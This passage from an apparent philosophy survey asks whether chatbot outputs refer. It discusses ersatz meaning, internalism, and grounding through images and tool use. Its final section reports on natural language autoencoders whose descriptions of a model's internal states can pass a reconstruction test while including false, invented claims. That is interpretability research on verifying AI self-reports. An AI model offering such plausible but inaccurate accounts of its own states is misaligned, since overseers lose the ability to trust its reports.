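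*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but argues that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such outputs have only an "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, we take it to mean the animals because that reading is more likely to teach us something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a reader who thought of cricket bats would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the answer. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to prefer a theory on which the words refer.

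Internalists about language may reject the question of whether words refer. Baggio and Murphy have written an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. If Chomsky is right that people refer and words do not, words have no reference for a model to inherit, and the only question left is whether the model itself can refer.

### Images, tools and action

The octopus and the dictionary are examples of systems that have only text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely partly on models having the same limitation when they say that models have no information about the things words stand for. Koch concludes from this limitation that a model cannot name something by pointing. Many current systems, however, also take in pictures, search the web and carry out tasks on a computer.

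A photograph of the window could settle which kind of bat a sentence is about. It can also give a system causal contact with a particular person or thing, like the indirect contact most people have with Jennifer Aniston. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. If training only rewards a system for matching pictures with captions, its states may have the function of matching files rather than tracking bats.

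A program's ability to act makes a bigger difference. A program that creates a file, names it and later opens it by that name has introduced a name for something it has dealt with, so its use of the name does not depend on a chain of human speakers. Suppose another program has to deliver a message to the dentist Weber, and its training rewards it only if he gets the message. The training could then favour internal states that track Weber himself rather than what raters believe about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the program intends anything, but that denial is harder to defend if the program keeps trying new addresses until it reaches him.

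### Reports on a model's own states

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in English. One copy of the model receives a state h and writes a short description of it. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the state. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction small:

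‖h − ĥ‖²

In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation among states.

Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can do well on this reconstruction test and still be false. Suppose it reads, "This state occurs with words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough to identify the state. If so, the second half could say instead that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the reconstruction might be just as good. They compare this to Kripke's metre stick, which fixes what "one metre" refers to without giving its meaning.

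The researchers' results support this worry. Removing a single true claim about the input text from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim also hurt more when its subject was related to the text than when it was unrelated, so the test partly rewards claims for being close to the truth, even when they are false. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training.

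Šekrst and Geld conclude that a state can cause a description without the description being about that state, just as fire causes smoke that isn't about fire. They think the reconstruction test supports only the causal link. To find out whether the description is right about what the state does, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

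That is good advice for checking whether a description is true, but a description can be about something without being true of it. Luke's sentence is about Peano although it is false, and a false description of a state can likewise be about that state. Altering the state would not show what makes the description about it. Before the main training, the researchers taught the first copy to write by giving it summaries of the text that the model had just processed, so its sentences may still be about that text, even though the state causes them.
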